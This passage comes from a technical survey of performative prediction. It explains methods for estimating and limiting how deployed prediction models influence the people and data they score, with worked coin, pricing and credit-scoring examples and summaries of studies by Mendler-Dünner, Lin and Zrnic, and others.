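The method requires the prediction to affect patients only through the treatment. The log must include any other information that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. It must also contain similar patients who received each treatment doctors would choose without the alarm. The paper's simulated example, as printed, does not meet this last condition. Once its model is running, everyone with a predicted risk above one half receives the action, so the regression must extrapolate to estimate their outcomes without it.

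A forecaster can use the same structure to avoid influencing the target. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives the example of policymakers who impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half. In the example, distancing prevents the cases and they are certain without it, so no published probability can be right. But a forecast of many cases without distancing and few cases with it is correct whatever the policymakers do. The forecast can still influence the decision about distancing, but this approach works only if it doesn't affect cases in any other way.

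### The census experiments

In 2022, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested their three conditions on census records of nearly 200,000 Californians. They fitted one predictor of income to the real data and used it to generate the log, then trained a second on randomly shuffled incomes to serve as the new model. They simulated each outcome as a linear function of the features, plus α times the prediction, plus noise. Finally, they fitted effect models to the log, with and without the prediction as an input, and measured each effect model's error under the new model.

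When the original predictor was linear and deterministic, adding its prediction as an input to the regression made transfer worse. The prediction was almost identical to the direct effect, so the regression could not separate the two and attributed the entire outcome to the prediction. It returned (1 + α)ŷ instead of the correct answer, the direct effect plus αŷ. Without the prediction as an input, the regression returned (1 + α) times the direct effect.

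By these formulas, under the new model, the regression that included the prediction has an excess squared error of d² for any α, while the one that left it out has an excess of α²d². With α = 0.5, adding the prediction quadruples the excess error. An analyst would not notice this in the log, because both regressions fit it equally well.

The researchers tested the three conditions separately by adding noise to the original predictions, giving the original predictor squared and interaction terms, or rounding its output to four values. In each case, the effect model that included the prediction did as well as one trained on data from the new deployment. In a further test with small neural networks, they gave the direct effect three hidden units. Including the prediction helped substantially once the deployed network had more than three hidden units.

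These results show that ordinary regression can find the effect when the conditions hold. They cannot show how often the conditions hold, because the researchers defined the response themselves as the sum of two parts. Real data would be a better test, but suitable datasets are scarce.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues blame this shortage partly on data collection, since benchmark datasets rarely include the predictions that people received, and they urge developers to record them. For a deterministic model, it would be enough to keep the inputs and the exact model version, because anyone could use them to recompute the outputs later. A system that adds random noise has to save each prediction as people saw it, because nobody can recompute the noise.

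### Good decisions without a full effect model

An analyst who assumes the wrong form for the response can miss the effect even when predictions are randomized. Kim and Perdomo give an example in which the feature x and the prediction ŷ are each either 1 or −1, and the chance of a good outcome is 0.5 + βxŷ. With β = 0.3, the chance is 80% when the prediction matches the feature and 20% when it does not. A logistic regression with separate terms for x and ŷ estimates a 50% chance for everyone, because neither is correlated with the outcome on its own. Adding the product of x and ŷ would solve the problem, but in a real application the analyst does not know which terms to add.

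Kim and Perdomo respond by asking for less than M. Their performative omnipredictor is a model of outcomes that must lead to decisions nearly as good as those of the best rule in a chosen class, for every loss in a chosen collection. It need not be correct for each person. The losses may conflict. For example, one could reward accurate forecasts while another rewards good outcomes regardless of accuracy.

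Their algorithm begins with a rough model, looks for a decision rule whose expected loss the model gets wrong, corrects the model, and repeats. In the example, the constant estimate implies that the rule ŷ = x leads to good outcomes half the time. The analyst can check this without deploying the rule, by picking out the records in which the random prediction equaled x. In those records 80% of outcomes are good, so the model needs correcting.

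The guarantee requires no assumption about the form of the response, and the omnipredictor can be simple even if the response is very complicated. The guarantee does require binary outcomes, a limited set of possible predictions, and data with predictions assigned uniformly at random. Kim and Perdomo leave learning from ordinary logs as an open problem.

An omnipredictor is less useful for removing influence than for minimizing performative risk. It is guaranteed to get average losses right for the rules it is compared against, and each of those losses depends only on the outcome that followed the prediction. A squared influence penalty compares two outcomes for the same person, with and without the prediction, so the guarantee does not cover it. An omnipredictor could get a rule's average effect right while misjudging how much the rule affects any particular person.

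### Testing for any effect at all

Before estimating an effect, a developer may want to know whether there is one. Gower-Winter and Krempl propose a test that the developer can run while collecting data, before training a model. The developer assigns each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by coin flip, records the outcomes, and compares the two groups' outcomes with a standard chi-squared test.

They also derive how many cases the test needs. If the chance of a positive outcome is p₀ after a prediction of 0 and p₁ after a prediction of 1, the number in each group is

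N = 3.841 × [2(p₀ + p₁) − (p₀ + p₁)²] / [2(p₀ − p₁)²]

for a 5% significance level. For chances of 50% and 62.5%, as in the coin example with no forecast and with the stable one, N is 121. For 50% and 51%, it is about 19,200. This formula sets the average test statistic equal to the threshold for significance, so a test of that size will find the effect only about half the time. The usual standard of an 80% chance of detection takes roughly twice as many cases.

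With any fixed number of cases, some effects are therefore too small to detect. Gower-Winter and Krempl call this range the region of indistinguishability. With 1,000 cases in each group and outcomes near 50%, it covers differences of up to about four percentage points. They suggest that deploying a model may be inappropriate if its effects may be subtle and random predictions would be too costly or unethical, unless some other method can detect the effects.

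They tried the test on data from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a statistically significant effect in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was negligible, and even with samples of 100,000 the test detected it only 52% of the time. One significant result out of two is weak evidence, and a position on a page is at best a stand-in for a prediction. The low detection rate still shows how hard it is to find small effects when outcomes are rare, as clicks are.

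The test compares averages, so it misses effects that cancel out. In Kim and Perdomo's example, half the outcomes in each group are good, even though the prediction changes every person's chance of a good outcome by 60 percentage points. The test can therefore provide evidence of an effect but cannot rule one out. To find effects that vary with the features, the developer has to model how they vary, which again risks misspecification.

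Detecting changes over time requires a different design. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for separating changes that a model causes in a stream of incoming cases from changes that would have happened anyway. The method divides the cases into groups by a feature, assigns a fixed prediction to each group, and swaps the predictions at regular intervals. If a prediction attracts more cases of the same kind, the number of those cases should rise and fall with the swaps. In simulated streams with no performative effect, the method raised a false alarm between 0% and 20% of the time, despite a significance level of 1%. It also became less sensitive as the deployed model handled a larger share of the cases.

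### Staying close to the logged outputs

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues advise developers to use these estimates only for small updates, changing the model gradually so that each version stays within a region where the previous log is still informative. The further a new model's predictions move from the logged ones, the more the conclusions depend on assumptions, and the more an error in those assumptions matters. In their experiments with 5,000 training records, the errors became larger and more variable as the old and new predictions moved apart.

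Both the people and the predictions may differ. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies models that influence both the people in a sample, such as an app's existing users, and the wider population. In the worst case it considers, the people in the sample behave as the model predicted and the population does the opposite.

An analyst who cannot identify the effect may still be able to bound it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes methods that assume the response changes smoothly, and others that report the full range of effects consistent with the data. In the earlier coin log, every forecast was 0.625 and heads came up 62.5% of the time. If the analyst assumes that the chance of heads changes by at most 0.3 for each unit of change in the forecast, a new forecast of 0.6 would produce heads between 61.75%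 and 63.25% of the time. With no forecast, again represented by zero, the chance could be from 43.75% to 81.25%.

Small updates are therefore useful for improving a model that is already running, but less useful for removing its influence, because the baseline may be very different from anything in the log.

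## Fitting a model of the response

A developer who can choose what to deploy can collect better evidence than the log of a single model provides. The usual method has three steps. First, the developer deploys a variety of models and records the data each produces. Second, the developer picks a family of possible distribution maps with a few unknown parameters and fits those parameters to the records. Third, the developer searches for the model with the lowest performative risk, using the fitted map in place of the real one. This search needs no further deployments, because a computer can simulate the data that the fitted map predicts for any model.

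Researchers developed this recipe to find the performative optimum, so they wanted to exploit the performative effect rather than remove it. But the second step produces a model of the effect, which is what an influence penalty requires.

### The two-stage method

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, apply the recipe to location families. In a location family, deploying a model shifts the data by an amount proportional to the model's parameters and changes nothing else:

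z = z₀ + Mθ

Here z₀ is drawn from a fixed base distribution, and M is an unknown matrix (unrelated to the function M(x, ŷ) in the previous section). For example, if a seller sets a price θ and average demand is 10 − 2θ, then M is −2. The method works as follows.

1. Draw n parameter vectors at random from a normal distribution, deploy each one, and record one data point from each.
2. Estimate M by least squares, choosing the matrix that minimizes the sum of ‖zᵢ − Mθᵢ‖².
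3. Deploy θ = 0 and record n more data points. If the assumed family is right, these contain no performative effect.
4. For any candidate θ, predict its data by adding the estimated Mθ to each point from step 3. Choose the θ with the lowest average loss on the predicted data.

The base records from step 3 could supply a counterfactual target, and a penalty would apply to the estimated influence, Mθ. Both uses assume that deploying θ = 0 has no influence, which is a convention here, as it was for the coin. For the seller, θ = 0 means giving the product away.

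Step 4 could be difficult, because performative risk can have several local minima even when the loss has only one. Miller and colleagues show that in a location family the performative risk can be convex however strong the effect is, which rules out false minima. In one of their examples, a model forecasts the margin in an election, and predicting a large margin discourages people from voting. If the forecast shifts the margin by an amount linear in θ, the forecast error is also linear in θ, so the squared error is convex.

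They also show that, in such a family, retraining can converge to the worst available model. Let θ lie between −1 and 1, let the data z always equal 0.75θ, and let the loss be θ²/2 − θz. Each round of retraining sets θ to the latest z, which is three quarters of the previous θ, so the model converges to zero, as the theorem of Perdomo and colleagues guarantees. But the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at zero.

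The excess risk of a model is its performative risk minus that of the performative optimum. If the response is a location family and the loss is smooth and strongly convex, the excess risk of the two-stage method is at most of order (d + m)/n, where d is the number of model parameters and m is the number of coordinates in each data point. The error in the estimate of M shrinks more slowly, like 1/√n, but near the optimum the excess risk grows with the square of that error, so a small error in M adds very little risk.

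In 2021 simulations by Miller and colleagues, the two-stage method needed a few thousand records to converge in a credit-scoring task, while a derivative-free method had not fully converged after a million. In a regression task, they raised the strength of the performative effect from 0.01 to 100. The two-stage method worked about equally well at both settings, but retraining made no progress at the higher one. The simulated responses belonged to the family that the method assumed, so these tests show how much a correct response model helps, but not how the method performs when the model is wrong.

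### Estimating the second term from past deployments

Performative gradient descent, which Izzo and colleagues introduced in 2021, estimates only how the data would change if the current model changed slightly, not the whole distribution map. The second term of the gradient requires only this local estimate. The method assumes that the data distribution has a known form except for some quantity f(θ), such as the mean of a normal distribution with a known spread.

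1. Make the first H updates by ordinary gradient retraining. After each deployment, record θ and an estimate of f(θ), such as the average of the new data.
2. From then on, compare the current θ and its estimated f with those of the last H deployments.
3. Fit the differences in f to the differences in θ by least squares. The coefficients estimate the derivative of f.
4. Use this derivative to compute the second term of the gradient, add the first term, take a step, and deploy the result.

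In the seller example, the loss is minus the revenue. Average demand was 6 at a price of 2 and is 4 at the current price of 3, so the estimated slope is −2. The first term of the gradient is −4, because with demand fixed at 4, raising the price by one unit would bring in 4 more. The second term is +6, because the same increase would lose two sales worth 3 each. The gradient is therefore +2, so the seller lowers the price. The two terms cancel at a price of 2.5, which maximizes revenue.

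This method does not require random exploration or any assumption about how people would respond to a very different model. Without these, it cannot estimate what the data would look like without the model, so it provides neither a counterfactual target nor a penalty measured against a distant baseline. It also needs a record of at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters, which rules out large models unless only a few of their parameters vary.

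The spacing between deployments also affects the accuracy of the estimated slope. If the seller's estimates of average demand can each be wrong by up to 0.1, the slope can be wrong by up to 0.2 when the prices are 1 apart, and by up to 2 when they are 0.1 apart. An error of 2 could lead the seller to conclude that price has no effect on demand. Wider spacing reduces this error, but if the true response is curved, the slope between two distant prices can differ from the slope at the current price.

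As the learner nears the optimum, its steps get smaller and its recent deployments become too similar to compare. In the analysis by Izzo and colleagues, the learner therefore stops once the estimated gradient falls below a threshold. If δ is the largest error in an estimate of f, their result suggests that progress ends after a number of updates proportional to δ^(−4/5). Measuring f ten times more accurately would allow about six times as many useful updates.

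In their simulations, the method found nearly optimal prices for five goods. It also trained a spam filter against spammers who altered their emails to get past it, and the filter's loss was about 9% lower than under gradient retraining. In a regression task, the method reduced the loss more than tenfold. Each simulation used the kind of distribution that the method assumed.

### Plug-in optimization and its error bound

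Lin and Zrnic asked what happens when the assumed family is wrong. Their plug-in method is a general version of the recipe.

1. Choose a family of distribution maps D_β, where β stands for the unknown numbers, and a random rule for picking which models to try.
2. Draw n models by that rule, deploy each one, and record a data point from each.
3. Fit β to the records, for example by least squares or maximum likelihood. Call the result β̂.
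4. Choose the θ with the lowest performative risk under the fitted map.

The family can be very simple. In one example, a share β of people do whatever the model predicts and everyone else behaves as before. In another, each outcome rises by β times the prediction. A third option is a weighted mixture of several candidate maps. Researchers can also derive a family from assumptions about what people want, as the next section explains.

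Let β* be the value that β̂ approaches as the number of records grows without limit. The method then has two sources of error. The misspecification error is the largest gap, over all θ, between the true performative risk and the risk under D_β*. The statistical error is the largest gap between the risk under D_β* and the risk under the map actually fitted. Lin and Zrnic prove that

excess risk ≤ 2 × (misspecification error + statistical error)

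To prove the bound, let e be the sum of the two errors, so that every model's fitted risk is within e of its true risk. The chosen model's true risk is then at most e above its fitted risk. Its fitted risk is no higher than that of the true optimum, because the method chose the model with the lowest fitted risk. The fitted risk of the true optimum is at most e above its true risk. The chosen model's true risk is therefore at most 2e above that of the true optimum.

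Under standard regularity conditions, the statistical error falls as n^(−1/2), up to a logarithmic factor. This rate depends on the number of unknowns in the response model rather than the number of parameters in the predictor, so the method can learn much faster than methods with no response model. The misspecification error does not fall as n grows.

A model family that is right about most people may be good enough. If a share p of the population responds arbitrarily and everyone else responds as the fitted map predicts, misspecification adds at most 4Bp to the excess risk, where B is the largest possible loss. With B = 1 and p = 2%, the bound is 0.08. That is a fairly weak guarantee for a forecaster whose total loss is around 0.2, although the actual excess may be much smaller.

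### A coin with a hidden curve

Lin and Zrnic illustrate misspecification by adding a quadratic term to the coin example. The true chance of heads is now 0.5 + 0.2θ + 0.1θ², but the forecaster does not know about the quadratic term and assumes the chance is 0.5 + βθ. To estimate β, the forecaster publishes forecasts drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and fits the line by least squares.

With unlimited data, the fitted slope is the true linear coefficient plus 0.1 times the average of θ³ divided by the average of θ². Under uniform exploration those averages are 1/4 and 1/3, so the slope is 0.2 + 0.075 = 0.275. The formula for the optimum of a straight-line coin then gives (1 − 0.275)/(2 − 1.1) = 0.806.

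The true performative risk is

PR(θ) = 0.5 − 0.8θ + 0.7θ² − 0.2θ³

This falls all the way from θ = 0 to θ = 1, so the true optimum is a forecast of 1.

| Published forecast | True chance of heads | Fitted chance of heads | True risk | Fitted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.806 (plug-in optimum) | 72.6% | 72.2% | 0.205 | 0.208 |
| 1 (true optimum) | 80% | 77.5% | 0.200 | 0.225 |

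The plug-in forecast has an excess risk of about 0.005. Ordinary retraining would settle at a forecast of 0.683, with an excess risk of about 0.016, so even the wrong response model removes about two thirds of the excess risk from ignoring the effect.

The misspecification error is 0.025, the gap between the two risks at a forecast of 1, so with unlimited data the bound is 0.05. The actual excess is about a tenth of the bound. The bound covers the case where the fitted map underestimates the risk of the chosen forecast and overestimates the risk of the optimum, both by the maximum amount, but here the map overestimates both risks.

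More data reduces the statistical error but not the misspecification error. In this example the statistical error equals the error in the fitted slope, which is typically about 0.78/√n. With 1,000 published forecasts it is about 0.025, the same as the misspecification error. With 100,000 it is about 0.0025, but the plug-in forecast is still close to 0.806.

The answer also depends on which forecasts the forecaster tries, even with unlimited data. If the forecaster explored only between 0 and 0.5, the slope would tend to 0.2375, because the curve is flatter there. The plug-in forecast would be 0.726, and its excess risk would more than double, to about 0.012. With a correct family, exploring a narrower range would make the estimate less precise but would not change the value it approaches.

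Exploration also means deploying worse forecasts on average. A forecast drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has an average risk of 0.283, compared with the 0.216 that retraining achieves. Similarly, if a bank deployed randomly chosen lending models, some would be bad for the people they scored.

### Low excess risk with the wrong effect

The plug-in forecast has a low excess risk partly because the true risk curve is nearly flat near its minimum. The estimate of the forecast's influence is less accurate. The true response has a slope of 0.2 at a forecast of 0 and 0.4 at a forecast of 1, but the fitted slope is 0.275 everywhere. For a forecast of 0.2, the fitted line overstates the influence by a quarter, at 5.5 percentage points instead of 4.4.

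Excess risk is a poor measure of how well a method has recovered the effect, because the loss is more sensitive to the effect at some forecasts than at others. An error in the estimated chance of heads changes the estimated risk by that error times 1 − 2θ. This is zero at a forecast of 0.5, where the squared error is 0.25 whether the coin lands heads or tails. The fitted map could be wrong about the chance of heads there by any amount and still give the correct risk.

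The chosen model can be exactly optimal even when the estimated effect is far off. Every straight-line coin with a slope of at least 1/3 has its optimum at a forecast of 1, so a forecaster who estimates the slope as 0.35 when it is really 0.49 will still publish 1 and have no excess risk. But the forecaster will believe that this forecast raises the chance of heads by 35 percentage points, when it raises it by 49.

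A better forecast can also come with a worse estimate of the baseline. In the quadratic example, the first line used the known baseline, a 50% chance of heads when the forecast is zero. If the forecaster has to estimate the baseline too, the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.3 and a baseline of 48.3%. The plug-in forecast moves to 0.833 and the excess risk falls to 0.004, but a counterfactual target taken from this line would be 1.7 percentage points too low.

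A response model can also be right on average but wrong for individuals. Lin and Zrnic warn that a coarse response model may fail to represent some demographic groups. Suppose one published forecast raises the chance of an outcome by 0.4θ for half the population and has no effect on the other half. A fitted slope of 0.2 matches the average effect but is wrong for every person. The risk depends only on the average effect, so both the misspecification error and the excess risk can be zero. However, a penalty on the squared influence on each person would average 0.08θ² if computed correctly, while the fitted slope gives 0.04θ², half the correct value.

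A developer who wants to minimize performative risk can tolerate such errors, but one who wants to limit influence needs to estimate the effect itself. That developer should judge a fitted map by how accurately it predicts the data under the baseline and under each candidate model. A later section covers the separate problem of omitting one of the ways a model affects people.

### The location-family experiment

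Lin and Zrnic tested the plug-in method on simulated data with 5 and 10 dimensions. The true response was linear in θ plus a quadratic term, whose size they varied with a parameter s. The method fitted only the linear part, so the fitted family was correct at s = 0. The loss was the squared distance between z and θ, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, and θ had a length of at most 1.

The experiments compared the plug-in method with performative gradient descent, derivative-free optimization, and a form of retraining that takes gradient steps and ignores the feedback. Each experiment ran ten times, with the other methods' step sizes and batch sizes tuned by grid search.

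The plug-in method's excess risk fell quickly in every case. It approached zero at s = 0 and, at higher values of s, levelled off at a value that reflected the size of the misspecification. Retraining also converged quickly, but to a suboptimal model. The excess risk of performative gradient descent and derivative-free optimization fell slowly.

Lin and Zrnic attribute the slowness of performative gradient descent to its estimate of the derivative, which is unstable when the model has more than one parameter. The quadratic term cannot explain the slowness, because the method assumes normal data with a known spread and a smoothly varying mean, and those assumptions held at every value of s. Izzo and colleagues had earlier reported smooth convergence with five prices, but they counted deployments and assumed that extra data from each one was easy to collect, whereas Lin and Zrnic counted every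 data point. With enough data per deployment, the differences between past models may be clear enough to use.

The experiment supports the claim that a somewhat wrong response model can be better than none when data are limited. It gives less support to using a fitted map to measure influence, because the reported outcome was excess risk, not the accuracy of the fitted effect. The quadratic term was also a mild misspecification, whereas a real population might respond abruptly to a threshold, or differently from one month to the next.

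### Confidence intervals for fitted maps

A developer who relies on a fitted map also needs to know how uncertain it is. Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, derive large-sample confidence intervals for the fitted β̂ and for the model chosen with it. Their results also cover cases where several learners, such as competing banks, affect one another's data.

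The intervals account for statistical error but not for misspecification. They are centred on the best model under D_β*, which may differ from the true optimum. For the quadratic coin with 10,000 published forecasts, the standard formula gives a typical 95% interval of 0.260 to 0.290 for the slope and 0.77 to 0.84 for the plug-in optimum. With a million forecasts, the second interval narrows to between 0.802 and 0.809, still around the wrong value, since the true optimum is 1.

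Zhang and colleagues say that under certain conditions their results also apply to the true optimum. Those conditions would have to keep the gap between the two optima small relative to the interval's width. In the coin example the gap is 0.194 at every sample size, while the interval narrows as data accumulates, so the conditions must fail once the forecaster has enough data.

They also propose a more precise way to fit β. Part of the uncertainty in an ordinary fit comes from which models the developer happened to draw during exploration. Since the developer chose the rule for drawing them, the developer can simulate as many more draws as needed. The new estimator uses a machine-learning method to predict how each drawn model shifts the fit, then replaces the average shift in the sample with the average over the simulated draws. In large samples, the result is at least as precise as the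 ordinary fit.

How much this helps depends on how wrong the family is. When a least-squares fit uses the correct family, the average error is zero at every θ, so there is no pull to predict and this doesn't help. In the quadratic coin, the family is only slightly wrong, and the variance of the slope would fall by less than 0.1%.

A learner can reach the stable point without an effect estimate, but needs one to calculate a confidence interval for it. Each round of retraining uses a finite sample, so the new model has some random error. That error changes the next round's data and so carries over into the next model. For the original coin, with a slope of 0.2, each round passes on 4% of the previous round's variance, and over many rounds the total variance becomes about 4% higher than that of a single round. With a slope of 0.9, it would be more than five times as high. Zhang and colleagues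 use a fitted distribution map to calculate how much error carries over. Their variance estimate is guaranteed to approach the right value if the assumed family contains the true map.

The developer can check the family using the varied deployments, which would not be possible with the log of a single model. The forecaster could add a θ² term to the fit and test whether its coefficient differs from zero. In the coin example, the forecaster would need about 13,500 published forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting the curve at the usual 5% significance level. By then the forecaster would already have a precise but misleading estimate of the slope. Adding the term also makes the standard error of the coefficient on θ about four times as large.

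Lin and Zrnic suggest using standard model-selection criteria to choose the response model's complexity, or fitting a flexible family such as neural networks when the developer has plenty of data and little idea of the true response. A flexible family can reduce misspecification error within the range of models the developer has tried, but its predictions outside that range still depend on the assumed form.

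## Models of how people respond strategically

The location families in the previous section describe how data shift but not why. When people know a model is scoring them, a developer can start from what those people want and work out how they would respond. Economists call this approach microfoundations. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe it as the basis of strategic classification, the study of classifiers whose subjects change their features to get a better result. This approach can leave the developer with a single number to estimate, but that number is useful only if people want what the theory assumes and pursue it competently.

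### The best-response model

In the standard model, a person with features x₀ knows the deployed rule and moves to the features x that maximize benefit minus cost. Lin and Zrnic apply it to strategic regression, where people want the highest score they can get. If the score is linear and the cost grows with the square of the distance moved, the person maximizes

θ·x − ‖x − x₀‖²/(2β)

where β measures how easily people move. At the maximum the derivative is zero, so θ = (x − x₀)/β, and therefore

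x = x₀ + βθ

Each feature moves by β times its weight in the score. If β = 2 and the bank's model gives savings a weight of 0.5, every applicant raises their savings by one unit. This is a location family with one unknown number, β, instead of a whole matrix. It also assumes that changing a feature affects only the score, so an applicant who saves more is no more likely to repay.

The developer first uses records from before deployment to centre the features on zero, then deploys models with different weights and estimates β as the value that minimizes the sum of ‖xᵢ − βθᵢ‖². This value is the sum of θᵢ·xᵢ divided by the sum of ‖θᵢ‖². If average savings are 1.1 at a weight of 0.5 and 1.9 at a weight of 1, with equal numbers of records, the estimate is (0.55 + 1.9)/(0.25 + 1) = 1.96. The developer does not need to track the same applicants before and after deployment.

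If this model of applicants' behavior is right, the developer can use β to calculate what an applicant's features would have been without the deployed model, x − βθ, and the change in features that an influence penalty would penalize, βθ.

### Bunching at a threshold

Many decisions are yes or no, so a higher score helps a person only if it reaches the threshold. For this case, Lin and Zrnic make the common assumption that everyone has the same budget β for changing their features. People below the threshold move to it if it is within that distance and otherwise stay where they are, so β can be estimated from the size of the resulting bunch.

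Suppose credit scores were originally spread evenly from 0 to 100. The bank starts lending to everyone who scores at least 60, and 8% of applicants now score almost exactly 60. In the original distribution, the 8% just below the threshold had scores between 52 and 60, so the estimated budget is 8 points. With 10,000 records, Lin and Zrnic's bound puts the sampling error below 1.4 points with 95% confidence.

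The budget shows only that a move of 8 points costs as much as the loan is worth. The bunch at 60 fits both a cost proportional to distance and a cost that grows with the square of the distance. If the loan were worth twice as much, the budget would rise to 16 points under the first assumption and 11.3 points under the second.

### Estimating an unknown cost

In *Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction*, Bracale, Somerstep and colleagues (2025) estimate the cost function from data, given a known benefit B. They point out that data cannot identify a completely general cost. If a developer deploys three models, people who start with features z make three different moves, and the records contain no information about what any other move would have cost them.

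They therefore assume that the cost is a Bregman divergence. This starts from a convex function φ and sets the cost of moving from z to z′ to the gap, at z′, between φ and its tangent at z:

c(z, z′) = φ(z′) − φ(z) − ∇φ(z)·(z′ − z)

Choosing φ(z) = ‖z‖²/(2β) gives the quadratic cost used above. Other choices can assign a higher cost to the same step in some places than in others, for instance near the top of the scale. The developer now has to estimate a function of one position instead of two.

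At the best response, moving slightly further would add as much cost as benefit, which means that

∇φ(z′) − ∇B(z′) = ∇φ(z)

The left side depends only on where people end up and the right side only on where they started. So if φ is correct, applying the left side to records from after deployment gives the same distribution as applying the right side to records from before. The method searches for the φ that brings these two distributions closest together. It measures the gap by optimal transport, which is based on how far the points of one distribution must move to produce the other. With several deployments, the method can also work without records from before the first one.

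Whether the data determine a unique cost function depends on the benefit. Bracale and colleagues show that one distribution from before deployment and one from after are enough to identify the cost if the benefit is strictly concave and peaks at a finite point. A linear benefit meets neither condition, and more than one cost can then fit the same data. Suppose a weight of 1 moves everyone by exactly one unit. A quadratic cost with φ′(z) = z fits this, but so does a cost with φ′(z) = z + 0.1 sin(2πz), because the sine term repeats every unit and cancels over a one-unit move. At a weight of 0.5, everyone moves by 0.5 under the first cost, but by between 0.33 and 0.67 under the second, depending on where they start.

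The method may also need a lot of data. Its guaranteed error shrinks like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of records and d is the number of features. Halving that error takes four times as many records with two features and about a thousand times as many with ten.

Bracale and colleagues use an example to show why guessing the cost is risky. Suppose that the outcome is x plus noise and that people raise x to get a higher prediction, without changing the outcome. A learner who assumes β = 1 will put a weight of 0.59 on x. If the true cost is a tenth of that, so that β = 10, the learner's expected squared error exceeds the noise variance by 12.3. Always predicting zero would exceed it by only 1.

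### What survives a wrong benefit

The developer may also be wrong about the benefit of a good score. If the developer thinks it is worth twice what it really is, the estimated cost also doubles. The two errors cancel, so the predicted moves are still right for every model.

Bracale and colleagues found that much of this robustness remains when the method assumes the wrong shape for the benefit. They took a real credit dataset, used the share of a person's credit limit in use as the feature, and simulated people whose benefit grew with its square root. The method assumed a logarithm or a cube root instead, and had 200 records from each distribution. The estimated costs were badly biased, but the predicted moves stayed close to the true ones, including for models that nobody had deployed. The predictions got worse as the model's weight increased, because larger moves took people into regions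 with few records.

In these tests, the assumed benefits were wrong but, like the true benefit, were proportional to the model's weight. A developer who misjudges how the benefit depends on the weight is less protected against error. If the true benefit grows with the square of the weight, halving the weight cuts the benefit to a quarter, but a developer who assumes proportionality expects it to fall by half. No cost function estimated at a single weight can correct this error.

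An influence penalty on people's moves depends only on their response, so it can tolerate some errors in the benefit. Estimating how much effort applicants spend on improving their scores requires the cost function itself, which the method gets wrong in these cases.

### A cost with the wrong shape

Errors in the shape of the cost function can do more damage. Suppose a move of size δ costs |δ|³/4. A person facing a weight of θ maximizes θδ − δ³/4, which gives θ = ¾δ², so δ = √(4θ/3). Small moves have almost no cost, so even a weak incentive moves people quite far. A developer who assumes a quadratic cost and has data only from a weight of 1 will estimate β = 1.155.

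| Weight | True move | Move predicted by the quadratic model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.155 | 1.155 |
| 0.5 | 0.816 | 0.577 |
| 0.1 | 0.365 | 0.115 |

If the developer lowers the weight from 1 to 0.1 to reduce the deployed model's influence, the fitted response model predicts a 90% reduction, but the actual reduction is 68%. A penalty on the squared move, calculated from that prediction, would be ten times too small at the lower weight.

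Trying weights from 0 to 1 would show the curve. But if the developer still fits a quadratic cost, the estimate of β becomes 1.39, and the predicted move at a weight of 0.1 is only 0.139. The method of Bracale and colleagues could not represent this cost either. With a Bregman divergence, how fast the marginal cost rises depends only on where the person is now, but here it depends on how far they have already moved.

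Lin and Zrnic used this cubic cost in their 2024 experiment on strategic regression. They simulated 5,000 people with five features and a yes-or-no outcome, and set the exponent in the true cost to 2, 2.5 or 3. Their plug-in method always assumed an exponent of 2. When the true exponent was 2, the method's excess risk quickly approached zero. With the other exponents it also converged quickly, but to a suboptimal model, as the plug-in bound allows. Retraining also converged to a suboptimal model, and derivative-free optimization improved slowly.

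They repeated the test on 1,500 records from a credit dataset, assuming that people could change only their education level and payment patterns. The results were similar, though the plug-in method's accuracy lead over retraining was smaller. As with the coin, a low loss does not show that the fitted response is right.

### People who respond imprecisely

Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, object to the assumption of perfect rationality. If everyone knows the rule and changes their features only when they gain by it, a yes-or-no decision must produce a spike of people at the threshold and an empty gap just below it. Allowing people to overshoot slightly does not fill the gap, since nobody in the model would make an effort that left them below the threshold.

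Real data often lack these features. In a dataset of American credit scores from 2003, when lenders commonly used a cut-off of 620 for prime-rate loans, the distribution of scores looks continuous. Yelp rounds restaurants' ratings to the nearest half star, which gives owners a reason to post fake reviews near the rounding points, but a 2012 analysis found no significant jump there. New York's high-school exit exams, where teachers knew the rule and could set the score exactly, did show jumps at the pass marks until reforms in 2012 largely stopped teachers from adjusting scores.

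Imprecise responses make the budget estimate unreliable. A bank that looked for bunching at 620 would have estimated a budget near zero. That estimate could mean that nobody had tried to raise their score, or that many people had tried and ended up with different scores.

A field experiment that Daniel Björkegren and colleagues reported in 2020 supports the second possibility. They gave people in Kenya an app that resembled a digital lender's and paid them if the app classified them as high earners. According to Jagadeesan and colleagues, participants who saw the coefficients of the classification rule tended to change their behavior in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. Those who did not see them often moved in the wrong direction.

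### How a few people can remove the stable point

Jagadeesan and colleagues also show that a stable point can disappear if a few people do not respond. Suppose again that scores run evenly from 0 to 100, and that an applicant who originally scored x has an x% chance of repaying. Everyone can add up to 10 points without becoming more likely to repay. The bank starts with a threshold of 50, so applicants from 40 to 50 move up to it. Only 45% of this group repay, so the bank's next model has a threshold just above them. Applicants adapt again, and the threshold keeps rising until it reaches 55. Applicants who started between 45 and 55 are now at the threshold, and half of them repay. Nobody is left just below it, so the bank has no reason to change the threshold.

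Now suppose that 1% of applicants never change their scores. Some of them stay between 50 and 55, and most of those would repay. When the threshold gets close to 55, the bank does better by dropping it to 50 and accepting them. Everyone else then adapts to the new threshold, and the threshold starts climbing again. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that in settings like this, no stable threshold exists whenever some people, but not all, do not respond. The retraining that earlier sections treated as needing no effect estimate then never settles.

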